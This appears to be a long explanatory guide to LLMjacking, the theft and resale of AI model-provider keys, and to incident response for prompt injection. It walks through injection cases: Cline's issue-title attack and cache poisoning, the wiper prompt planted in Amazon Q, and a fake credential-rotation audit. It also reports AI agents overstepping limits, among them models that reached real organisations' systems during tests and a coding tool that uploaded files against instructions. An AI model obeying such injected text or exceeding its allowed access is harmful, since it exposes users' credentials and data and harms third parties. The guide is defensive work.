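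2. **Test.** The thief sends the provider a tiny request to see if the key works. One group in Google's research asked for a single token of output, and its victims' detection tools noticed nothing.
3. **Grade.** A working key may reach only a cheap model, or it may reach the most expensive one with no spending limit. In the campaign that Pillar Security studied, the group's testers listed the models each server offered and judged the quality of the answers, as SecurityWeek reports.
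4. **Resell.** The thief adds the key to a pool. A reseller's gateway takes requests from paying customers, attaches a stolen key to each and passes it to the real provider.
5. **Spend.** The customers use the models, and the shop gets the bill.

A thief with a cloud key may have to do more work at the grading stage. Business Standard (2026) describes a May 2026 case that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a long-term key for a cloud identity and checked what it could do, but the cloud service refused access to the AI models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised their own permissions and used the administration website to complete the steps the provider requires before turning the models on. The permission setting worked at first but failed because the same identity could change it.

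Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers", and Unit 42 calls them "transfer stations". The resellers advertise openly on Chinese-language shopping sites such as Taobao, and many run on one of two free programs, new-api and one-api. The service that Pillar Security found, silver.inc, offered models from more than 30 providers and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Another, Jet Night, sells unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

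Many buyers are developers who just want a cheaper service. The reseller can send their prompts to a worse model than the one they paid for and can search the prompts for sensitive data. If a contractor working for the shop used a transfer station, customers' details might pass through a criminal's server even though nobody had stolen anything from the shop.

The resellers' software switches between keys automatically, so revoking the shop's key stops the shop's losses but does little damage to the reseller, who has other keys. Thieves may also create their own accounts and keys to keep their access, as David reports attackers did in Google's cases. Revoking the leaked key would have done little against an attacker described by Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page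 to see how much the attack was costing.

### What the victim pays

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on incidents that its Mandiant team handled during the year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, on three continents. Its main figures, as quoted by Muncaster, are fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before anybody revoked the access.

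At $100,000 a day, the thief spends about $70 a minute. Half an hour's delay costs roughly $2,000, which many companies could bear, and a weekend's delay costs $200,000.

In a much faster case, an attacker made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours. Google also describes a reseller that shifted almost $1 million in model costs to one victim, and the details suggest Jet Night was involved in both. If the calls and the bill belong to the same incident, each call cost a little under $2. If the whole bill also built up within those eight hours, the victim was losing about $2,000 a minute.

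Unit 42 reports something similar from its own cases, in which charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim discovered and contained the theft.

| Case | Requests | Period | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, July 2024 | 61,000 | 3 hours | About 6 |
| Google, 2026 | More than 500,000 | Less than 8 hours | At least 17 |
| CrowdStrike, May 2026 | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | About 1,700 |

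The number of requests is a poor measure of their cost. Unit 42 estimates that a transfer station can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or less than ten cents a call. But sending a long document to the best model can cost hundreds of times as much as asking a cheap one a short question. An alarm based on the number of calls could therefore miss an expensive theft. One based on the bill might go off late, because some providers total usage only at intervals.

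These figures also come from the worst cases, because companies call in Mandiant or Unit 42 when something has gone badly wrong. The companies that publish them all sell security services, and none gives a typical loss. A small business with a low spending limit might lose a few hundred dollars and find out from its monthly bill.

If the shop has a spending limit, however, the thief can use up its monthly allowance. The provider then refuses the shop's own requests too, and the assistant stops answering customers even though nobody decided to turn it off. Unit 42 finds that victims also have very little chance of recovering what the AI service has billed.

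### Data theft and attacks on other companies

The bill is the easiest harm to notice, and an owner who finds it may not look for others. A credential that runs models may also give access to other resources. In late 2026, Microsoft and Amazon both reported on attackers who used ARTEX, a free framework of AI agents that its developer built to help companies test their own security. ARTEX agents can search for a weakness, exploit it and decide what to try next with little human help.

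Microsoft's report of 5 November describes agents that searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets and then used them to enter the organisations they belonged to. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October a single internet address was signing in with leaked secrets that still worked. In one case the attackers took data from the victim's storage and from its Azure Key Vault, the Microsoft service where companies keep keys and passwords, and ran AI models at the victim's expense.

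The theft from the key vault matters most for the response. Only one secret had leaked at first, but after the theft the victim did not know how many the attackers had, so it had to treat everything in the vault as stolen. Revoking the original secret would have closed that route but left the attackers with all the others.

An application that serves many customers may have access to each customer's part of Microsoft's cloud, and anyone who holds the application's secret has the same access. Jones reports that the attackers used the secrets to sign in to such "downstream" organisations, whose own keys had never leaked. The security company Todyl had described an overlapping campaign from the same internet address a day earlier, so Microsoft is not the only source for the finding.

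A thief can also exploit an account's reputation to send messages. Another operator who took hrbrmstr's decoy keys showed no interest in AI and asked Amazon how many emails and text messages the account could send. Messages from an established company's account are more likely to reach an inbox, and recipients will blame the company.

Amazon found a more direct link between LLMjacking and attacks on others through MadPot, its worldwide network of decoy computers. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, the decoys received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' own working notes. These notes were in effect a record of the attackers' campaigns.

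The notes showed that the attackers stole keys to AI models and used them to power their own agents, according to Baba Aissa's *Pirater pour survivre* (2026). The agents looked for more keys on GitHub, npm and the Python package library PyPI, according to GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026). They also tried and failed to forge identity checks. An attacker working this way pays for neither staff nor computing. A victim that revokes a stolen key may interrupt an attack on an unrelated company.

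John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, makes the same point in Sugue's article, warning of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies leave their AI accounts unprotected.

ARTEX is widely used. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, mostly to speed up things they already did. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* reports that the FBI has traced campaigns back to at least August 2026, in industries from health care to semiconductors. The developer took the original off GitHub in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

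### How quickly thieves use a stolen credential

Several groups have measured how fast all this happens. Their results range from seconds to hours, in large part because they timed different things.

| Source | What it observed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| hrbrmstr | Decoy Amazon keys in files on fake servers, August and September 2026 | First attempt to call a model within 10 seconds of the theft, on two occasions |
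| Amazon, December 2026 | A decoy server offering tools to AI agents | Keys tested within 10 seconds; 94 actions in 12.7 minutes |
| Unit 42 | Real incidents with exposed keys | Keys in a reseller's pool within minutes |
| SecurityWeek, on Pillar Security's research | AI servers open to the internet | Testing 2 to 8 hours after the first scan |
| Todd, on the FBI's alert | Real intrusions with ARTEX | Some reached privileged access in under 3 hours |

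hrbrmstr's experiment is the cleanest of these. With a colleague, the blogger ran a small group of fake servers holding files that seemed to contain cloud keys. Each key was a canary token, a fake credential that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys, and within ten seconds it was trying to call the cheapest text model on Bedrock. It tried 19 times. Amazon refused every request, because the keys had no permission to do anything. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels did the same with another stolen key, again ten seconds after the theft.

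The choice of the cheapest model available suggests that this was a test. Access to that model is unlikely to be the reason for stealing a key, but calling it is an almost free way to check that the key works. hrbrmstr thinks the operator may have wanted to resell the keys, use them, or find out what else the account allowed. The decoys refused every request, so the experiment could not show which.

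It also doesn't show that every exposed key is treated this way. The thieves took 52 sets of keys over six days, and the ten-second figure comes from two occasions. One operator, or a few who shared a script, may have made all the attempts on Bedrock.

*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a later Amazon test that let an intruder go further. The test used a decoy that posed as a server that offers tools to AI agents. An attacking agent asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading it, picked out the one that returned cloud keys. It tested the keys within ten seconds. Then, without making a typing error, it spent nearly 13 minutes listing the account's storage and users and setting up scheduled jobs that would let it return.

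This was one agent on one decoy, so the speed is possible but not necessarily typical. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that Amazon has also recorded a rise of about 800% in attempts against AI systems over six months. An attempt on a decoy is not a successful theft, but a real server left open on the internet would presumably attract some of the same attackers. Sysdig warns that attackers will test any exposed service, often within hours.

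All the shortest times are measured from when a thief takes the key, which may be long after the owner's mistake. Demir and colleagues found working keys that had been on public pages for a year. Thieves may not have noticed some of these keys and may have used others sparingly, which testing whether a key still works cannot detect. An owner who discovers an old leak therefore can't take a normal bill as proof that nobody has the key.

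The decoys can give an earlier warning. A thief cannot easily distinguish a canary from a real key, so one who immediately tests everything also sets off the alarm immediately. Tracebit, the company whose canaries hrbrmstr used, ran ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud. According to its *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, the agents touched a canary in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and designed the test, and an attacker who already has a single valid key may never encounter a canary. Still, the result agrees with what hrbrmstr saw from real thieves.

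Replacing keys on a schedule is too slow to help with a theft like the one in Tokyo. As hrbrmstr points out, if the shop changes its keys every night and a file leaks at nine in the morning, the thief has a working key for most of the day. To act before the expensive calls began, the shop would have to notice the first test call, which might use only a fraction of a cent of its credit.

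## How does one kind of incident lead to the other?

An attacker can use a prompt injection to steal a credential, or use a stolen credential to plant an injection. Both could happen to the shop's support assistant, one after the other.

Suppose a developer is debugging the lookup tool and has the application add the full text of every failed database request to the prompt, so that the model can explain what went wrong. That text includes the OAuth token. An attacker writes a ticket about an order that does not exist and asks for the technical details of any error. The lookup fails, the token enters the prompt, the model copies it into its reply, and the email tool sends the reply to the attacker.

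If the token allows edits as well as reads, the attacker can add instructions to the delivery notes on thousands of orders. Whenever a customer with one of those orders writes in, the lookup tool fetches the note and the assistant reads the attacker's instructions. Revoking the token stops the attacker from adding more instructions, but the existing ones stay in the database.

### From injection to theft: Cline

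Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated job on GitHub to sort new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post. The job put each issue's title into a prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and allowed the agent to run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on the machine running the job.

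The job had little worth stealing, only an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token that could not change Cline's code. The tokens for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to a separate job that released a test version every night. But the two jobs shared a cache, a store of saved files that speeds up later runs. An attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker posts an issue with a title that tells the agent to install a helper program before it continues.
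2. The agent installs the program, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The code puts altered files in the cache.
4. The nightly job loads those files. The attacker's code now runs beside the publishing tokens and can send them out.

The attacker only needed the model to run one command. The publishing tokens never entered the model's prompt, so keeping secrets out of prompts would not have protected them.

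Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), Khan reports testing the injection on a copy of the project, where the agent ran the code in every attempt. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition. The model may have complied because installing a package is a routine step in software work. The test tokens were also as powerful as the ones for Cline's main releases, because the sites that distribute Cline did not separate the two.

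Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, tried three more times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the job within about half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. The maintainers checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one. The next day, someone anonymously emailed Khan to say they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on and, according to Khan's timeline, Cline replied on 11 February that all the old tokens were invalid.

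At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the token that still worked to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. It was available for about eight hours before Cline replaced it and revoked the right token. Cline found no other change in the program and no sign that anyone had taken users' data, but the thief could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

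The evidence that the thief got in through an issue title is circumstantial. Khan found nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February that had failed in a way typical of a tampered cache, and calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline based on public GitHub records, lists a series of test issues that an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", opened up to 31 January. These dates are consistent with entry through an issue title and suggest that the theft happened before Khan's article appeared.

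An attacker has a shorter route if a credential is in a file the agent can read. *GitInject* (2026) tested agents that review proposed changes to a project's code. By default, a standard GitHub step saves an access token in a settings file next to the code. Text in the description of a proposed change got a reviewer built on OpenAI's Codex to disclose a live token from that file. The same text failed against a reviewer built on Claude, though different wording might have worked. An assistant built on Google's Gemini was safe from this attack whatever the wording, because its developers had configured the job not to save the token.

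### From theft to injection: Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times by July 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025).

The extension's code is public, and anyone can propose a change to it. The person who claimed responsibility for the attack said they proposed one on 13 July. In a bulletin on the theft technique, AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explains that its build service could automatically run a stranger's proposed code, which could then copy a GitHub access token from the build machine's memory. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that the stolen token had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the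 token to add a prompt to the extension's code, and version 1.84.0 delivered the prompt to users on 17 July.

404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the planted text. The text told the model that it was an agent with access to the computer's files and command line, and that its goal was to return the system "to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. SC Media reports that the text also told the agent to keep running until it had finished.

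The prompt did no damage because the code around it contained a syntax error and failed to run, according to AWS. As a result, nobody learned whether the assistant would have followed the prompt. The attacker told 404 Media that the prompt was a warning and that they had made it defective on purpose. Both accounts may be true, since the error could have been deliberate. Either way, AWS had shipped the prompt to its users, who were safe only because it didn't work.

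AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the planted text, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. As with the shop's delivery notes, revoking the credentials did not remove what the thief had written, and existing copies of 1.84.0 kept the text until their users updated.

The text was also in an unusual place for an injection, inside the assistant's own software, so a filter that scans emails and documents would have missed it. Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told SC Media that a check inside the editor or agent could still catch such text if an extension had been tampered with.

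### How often secrets get into the text that models read

Many thefts need no injection, because people and programs put credentials into prompts themselves. For *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) searched 14 months of logs from CAI, an open-source AI agent for security testing that sends its logs to its maker by default. In 1,059 of 230,935 sessions (0.46%), the user had pasted at least one credential into a prompt. At that rate, a company whose staff ran 10,000 sessions a month would expect about 46 with a pasted credential.

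Users typically pasted a whole settings file with a short request to continue. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions. Each pasted secret goes to the model provider, and copies may remain in the agent's log and in monitoring systems.

The rate may not apply to other workplaces. Security testers handle more credentials than most staff, and 572 of the sessions contained login tokens, mostly from web traffic the testers had captured. Some of those tokens may have belonged to practice systems. But OpenAI project keys also appeared in 256 sessions, under 112 usernames. The search recognised credentials by format and did not test whether they worked.

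Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, ran a similar search on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. Over nine days of posts and comments, they found 572 matches for API key patterns, from 101 of 27,269 agents (about 0.4%). These too are unconfirmed, and some may be examples or fakes. Any real keys were publicly visible on a site where the same search found 5,105 attempts to manipulate other agents.

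Coding assistants also collect secrets that nobody pasted into them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find its settings during a routine code review, so it read the computer's stored variables instead and exposed live passwords. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* cites a test in which xAI's coding tool sent a file of secrets to the company unredacted. In another test, the tool uploaded an entire project after the user had told it not to read any files.

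Assistants can leave secrets in files that developers later publish. Claude Code saves a user's "Don't Ask Again" choices in a settings file, and the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public projects. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), Apiiro found another 1,160 in places such as older versions of the projects and saved agent conversations.

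Attackers look for credentials in prompts. The security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI providers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that attackers used secrets from prompts sent to three of the providers, in some cases even though Dragos had asked the providers not to keep any data.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers of a leak of prompts they had sent to its model-hosting service in June and July. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that an AI coding agent caused the leak by publishing a credential in the company's public code. The agent made this mistake during ordinary development work. The credential gave an intruder access to a private store of prompt samples, which included five decoy credentials that researchers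 had planted.

An attack on Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, shows how a read-only key to such records can lead to write access. According to Foma's (2026) summary of the company's November notice, the attacker began with an exposed key that Cursor had issued to another AI company, Fireworks. The key could only read files, but these were records of coding-agent sessions, and a few contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these credentials to reach Cursor's online tools and then its internal systems, and put a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users could have received it in about eleven hours. The summary does not mention a planted prompt, but someone who can replace an assistant's extension can also change its instructions, as the Amazon Q attacker did.

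### Keeping secrets outside the model's text

Developers can reduce these leaks by having a separate service hold the credentials and attach them to requests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a service, called a vault. The agent specifies a request and the connector to use, such as the customer database. The vault attaches the credential only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector. The agent receives the database's response without ever handling the credential.

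The shop's code already attaches its credentials outside the prompt. A separate vault adds protection when an agent can run code or read files, because the agent could otherwise find credentials on the machine where it works.

Kenney and colleagues, who work for the vault's maker, Corvic AI, tested the vault on 27 September 2026 by running code in the isolated environment that agents use and checking whether it could find or leak a credential. The code made an authenticated request to GitHub without having the token. It found no secrets in 20 stored variables or in 12 file locations where credentials are often kept. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no sign of a credential. All 16 checks gave the expected result. A connector to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the key did not leak.

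The product's own maker ran this small test, and none of the 16 checks was a prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues say that running an established injection benchmark would be the most valuable next step. They also used their own judgment to score several threats from 1 to 25, multiplying likelihood by impact.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
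| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The vault helps least with excessive permissions, because an injected model can misuse a credential it never sees. A vault would not have stopped the ticket that got the shop's assistant to email three other customers' records to an attacker. The model would have requested the same three lookups, the vault would have attached the token to each one, and the database would have returned the records. To stop this, the shop needs ordinary code that checks whether the person who wrote the ticket owns the order. Kenney and colleagues recommend such checks, narrower permissions, and human approval for actions such as transfers and deletions.

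Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. Cline no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, and its build system now proves its identity to npm when it publishes. Code that an attacker inserted into the release job might still publish something during that run, but the attacker could not copy a token and use it eight days after the maintainers thought they had fixed the problem.

### What responders should check

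Evidence of an injection is a reason to look for stolen credentials, and a stolen credential is a reason to look for planted text. How far to look depends on what the model could reach and where the credential could write. For the shop, the checks might be these:

| What the shop has found | What to check next |
|---|---|
| A ticket that steered the assistant | Whether any prompt, tool result or error message in that session contained a credential |
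| An injected agent that ran code | Every credential on that machine, and every job that loads files from it |
| A stolen database token that can make changes | Order notes and other records that the assistant reads |
| A stolen credential for the shop's documents or software | Every document or release that someone could have changed with it |
| A stolen model-provider key | Files stored with the provider, if the key gives access to them |

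Checking whether one incident led to the other may be quick. If the stolen key can only run models, the thief can resell it or run up a bill but cannot use it to change what the assistant reads. Likewise, an injection cannot expose a key if neither the model nor any code it can run has access to that key.

The search has to start from when the weakness appeared. Cline audited every release since 21 December, the day it added the issue-sorting job, and compared its npm packages with the source code file by file. AWS advised customers who might have the same weakness to check the code's change logs for unusual activity involving their build credentials. It also told those whose build service automatically ran strangers' code to replace any credential that could make changes.

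Evidence files can leak secrets. Foma planted a fake credential in an error record of Hermes, an open-source AI agent, then tested a tool that collects evidence from the agent. The tool copied the full credential into the evidence file. A responder who shares such a file with a supplier could be giving them a working credential.

The logs may also contain the attacker's instructions, so an investigator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the logs could trigger the injection again. *GitInject* describes an injection that poses as a credential-rotation audit and tells the agent to post its token. During a real incident, when staff are replacing credentials, that request could easily pass for part of the response.

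## How does the response differ from that to an ordinary application incident?

Security teams usually work from playbooks, which are written instructions for handling one type of incident. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) observe that most teams have mature playbooks for ransomware and hijacked cloud accounts, but very few have one for discovering that attackers have been injecting prompts into a live assistant for three weeks.

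The shop can reuse more of its existing playbooks for some incidents than for others. The table compares prompt injection and a leaked model-provider key with two older problems, SQL injection in the shop's website and a leaked password for its customer database.

| Stage | SQL injection | Leaked database password | Prompt injection | Leaked model-provider key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Parameterised queries; web and database logs | Narrow permissions; a list of programs that use the password | Logs of prompts, replies and tool calls; limits on each tool in ordinary code | A spending cap; a list of programs that use the key |
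| Detect | Pieces of database commands in a web form | Logins from unfamiliar places; unusually large reads | A tool call that the customer's request does not explain | Unexplained usage or charges |
| Investigate | Send the same input to a test copy and watch it work again | Read the database's own logs | Reconstruct the session from logs, because the same text may fail next time | Ask the provider for usage records |
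| Contain | Block the input or close the page | Revoke the password | Turn off a tool, a data source or the whole assistant | Revoke the key |
| Eradicate | Rewrite the query, which removes the flaw | Replace the password and close the leak | Delete planted text and narrow the tools; the weakness remains | Replace the key and close the leak |
| Recover | Correct altered records and reopen the page | Correct altered records and watch for new logins | Correct records and wrong answers; test repeatedly | Dispute the charges and watch the bill |
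| Who has to help | Web developers and the security team | Database administrators and the security team | Security, application, AI and privacy staff, and perhaps the provider | The key's owner, the security team and the provider |

The columns for the two leaked secrets are nearly the same. Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in almost every row, although both attacks get a system to treat an outsider's text as a command.

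### A leaked key is almost an ordinary incident

A team should respond to a leaked model-provider key as it would to a leaked database password. It should revoke the key, issue a new one, close the leak and work out what the thief did. CoSAI even includes a case with no AI in it, the 2019 theft from the American bank Capital One. The intruder exploited a badly configured firewall to get temporary cloud credentials and copied personal data on more than 106 million people. The bank had logs of the intruder's activity, but it learned of the theft only when an outsider reported it.

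An attacker with a leaked AI key runs up charges for the shop for as long as the key works, at about $70 a minute in Google's worst cases. A leaked database password, by contrast, may let an attacker copy every customer record in a few minutes, and revoking the password afterwards doesn't bring the records back.

The resale market also makes the investigation harder. A reseller's customers write the prompts, and they may not know the key is stolen, so the prompts reveal little about the thief. Blocking the reseller's internet address doesn't help for long because the reseller can use another. The shop's own logs don't show these calls, so the shop has to rely on the provider's records of when the thief used the key, with which models and for how many tokens.

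### What changes with prompt injection

Developers can permanently fix an SQL injection flaw, but prompt injection has no equivalent fix. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

The partial repairs can also have side effects. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, a stricter system prompt, new filters, narrower permissions, further training or a newer model can each change behaviour that seems unrelated. If the shop tells its assistant never to reveal order details, for example, the assistant may stop telling honest customers when their own kettles will arrive. The shop therefore has to test ordinary requests as well as attacks before it turns the assistant back on.

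Detection is harder because an injection can look like normal use. As Meghnagi and colleagues point out, when an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data, network equipment records an ordinary request and a response with status 200, the standard code for success. The attacker needs no malicious software, stolen password or break-in.

The harm may also lie only in what the model told people. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from a nonprofit project best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, cites Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but an attacker could use an injection to cause the same kind of harm. If a planted document makes the shop's assistant tell customers that they have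 no right to a refund, the database is intact and no data has leaked. Restoring a backup would not correct what customers were told, so the shop has to find everyone who received that answer and correct it.

Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four groups that own part of the problem: the security operations centre, the team that runs the AI platform, the owner of the application, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that nobody will respond if the company hasn't settled who does what. The model provider is a fifth party, outside the company, and the shop cannot inspect its model. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the computers it runs on, while the application's owner handles prompts, filters and incident detection. The provider cannot tell whether order 4127 belonged to the person who asked about it.

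CoSAI's sample chart of duties gives an incident commander the final say on taking a model offline and assigns the work to an AI engineer. Legal staff advise, and communications staff are only told of the decision. A small organization can divide the duties the same way between two people, as long as both know their roles before an incident.

### What to keep in the logs

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend logging at least prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. CoSAI adds several more items, including the time, the model version, and an identifier that links the records of one session. In one example, an attacker used a fake notice from the fraud team to get three strangers' order records by email.

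| What the shop logs | What an investigator would learn |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | Which customer account sent the ticket, and when |
| The full prompt | That the ticket contained a false notice from the fraud team |
| The model's raw replies | That the model asked for three orders the customer had not placed |
| Retrieved documents | Whether any instructions came from a stored document instead of the ticket |
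| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Whose records the database returned, and the address they went to |
| Model name, version and settings | Which model followed the instructions |
| Trace number | That the ticket, lookups and email were all part of one request |

The trace number matters most when a request passes through several programs. The application creates the number when the ticket arrives and attaches it to every model call, lookup and email that follows. Without it, an investigator must match the database's list of lookups to the mail system's list of emails by time, and on a busy afternoon dozens of tickets may fit the same times. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording such traces.

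Keeping these logs conflicts with customers' privacy, because their tickets contain addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details. Meghnagi and colleagues would treat the logs as an archive of sensitive data, restricting access, limiting how long they are kept and masking details where possible. They add that a log is useless if the company has no legal right to keep it.

Masking and time limits can make an incident harder to investigate, however. If the shop removes order numbers and email addresses, it can't tell whose data leaked. If it deletes logs after two weeks, it can't trace a document that an attacker planted three months ago. One compromise is to replace each customer's name with a code and keep the list of codes somewhere more secure, so that investigators can identify victims but ordinary staff cannot. The shop can remove credentials completely, because an investigator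 needs to know that a token appeared in a prompt but not what the token was. Leaving them in is dangerous because an intruder may find them, as happened at Cursor, where session records contained working credentials.

CoSAI suggests deciding during system design how long to keep records, partly because storage is limited. It also tells responders to copy the evidence before they contain the incident. For instance, resetting the assistant's memory stops a planted note from working but may destroy the only copy of it. Saving the note first need not delay the reset if the shop has automated the copying.

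### Why investigators don't rely on repeating the attack

An investigator can confirm an SQL injection by sending the input again. This test is less reliable with a language model, which usually picks each token partly at random, so the same ticket can produce a refund one day and a refusal the next. The provider may also have updated the model, or a stored document may have changed. CoSAI considers it essential to keep the model's raw output because investigators can't count on reproducing it.

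Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs (21%) it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. This was not a prompt injection, but the same problem arises when investigating one.

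Suppose a test goes wrong 21% of the time. A single run would show nothing unusual 79% of the time. If the runs are independent, five would still miss the behaviour about 31% of the time, and an investigator would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An investigator who tried the malicious ticket twice and saw the model refuse both times could easily dismiss a real attack.

Repeating the attack on the live system could repeat the harm, by issuing another refund or emailing the records again. Investigators need a separate copy of the system with fake customers and tools that have no real effects.

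Responders use the logs to establish what happened during the incident. They then test the attack repeatedly in a safe copy of the application to estimate how often it works and whether a repair has made it succeed less often. This is consistent with OWASP's suggested response team, which includes an analyst who reproduces malicious prompts.

Logs help only if the investigator searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. An AI agent had helped to choose the transcripts and had left out a set from other tests with internet access. Staff came across the missing transcripts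 in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for traces of internet use, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The mistake in July was in deciding which records to read. The shop could make the same mistake by searching only tickets that contain suspicious phrases. Searching for every lookup of an order that didn't belong to the ticket's author would also find attacks with unfamiliar wording.

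Few companies can read so many records without AI, but Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a model's safety training may make it refuse to analyse malicious prompts. They recommend arranging access to another model in advance, such as one the company can download and run in isolation. CoSAI also recommends isolation, because attackers may target the analysis tools.

The investigator must also work out what the attacker could have reached. In the false-notice case, the tool-call log lists three orders, and the shop can be fairly confident the attacker saw no others through the assistant. If the session also exposed the OAuth token, that log is no longer enough, because the attacker may have used the token elsewhere. The database logs may show what the attacker read. If they don't, the shop has to assume the attacker read everything the token could open.

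### Signals of each kind of incident

No single signal identifies an incident, because each has innocent explanations.

| Incident | What staff might notice | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database commands typed into a form, followed by database errors | A security test that the shop ordered |
| Leaked database password | A login from a new place; thousands of records read in one go | A new server or a backup |
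| Prompt injection | A lookup of someone else's order; several blocked requests, then one that succeeds; part of the system prompt in a reply | A customer asking about a relative's order |
| Leaked model-provider key | Calls that no application logged; use of a model the shop never uses | A developer testing something new |
| Provider fault | Different answers to the same test questions; errors or delays for many customers | A change in the shop's own software |
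| Model error without an attacker | A wrong action that nothing in the prompt asked for | Planted text that nobody has found yet |

Meghnagi and colleagues combine three methods to detect prompt injection. Fixed rules look for known attack phrases, but attackers can reword those. A classifier judges whether a prompt or reply seems malicious whatever its wording, though EchoLeak got past one. Behavioural monitoring flags unusual sequences of tool calls or sudden increases in document searches, which an attacker may find harder to disguise. Meghnagi and colleagues would apply these checks to the model's output as well as its input, since a leak may show up only in the reply.

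One of OWASP's sample rules for automatic alerts triggers when more than 50 requests from one internet address fail a content check within ten minutes. This would catch a program that sends attempts rapidly, but a patient attacker could avoid it. At the lowest success rate in the Gray Swan competition, an attacker needs about 139 attempts for an even chance of success. At five a minute, those attempts would take about 28 minutes and never exceed the limit. An attacker could also spread them over several addresses, and a well-disguised injection might not fail the check at all.

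OWASP also suggests computing a hash, a short code derived from a text, for each known malicious prompt and checking the hashes of new prompts against the list. With an ordinary hash, changing one letter gives a completely different code, so this method finds only exact copies. OWASP recommends software that compares meanings as well, which is better at finding reworded versions.

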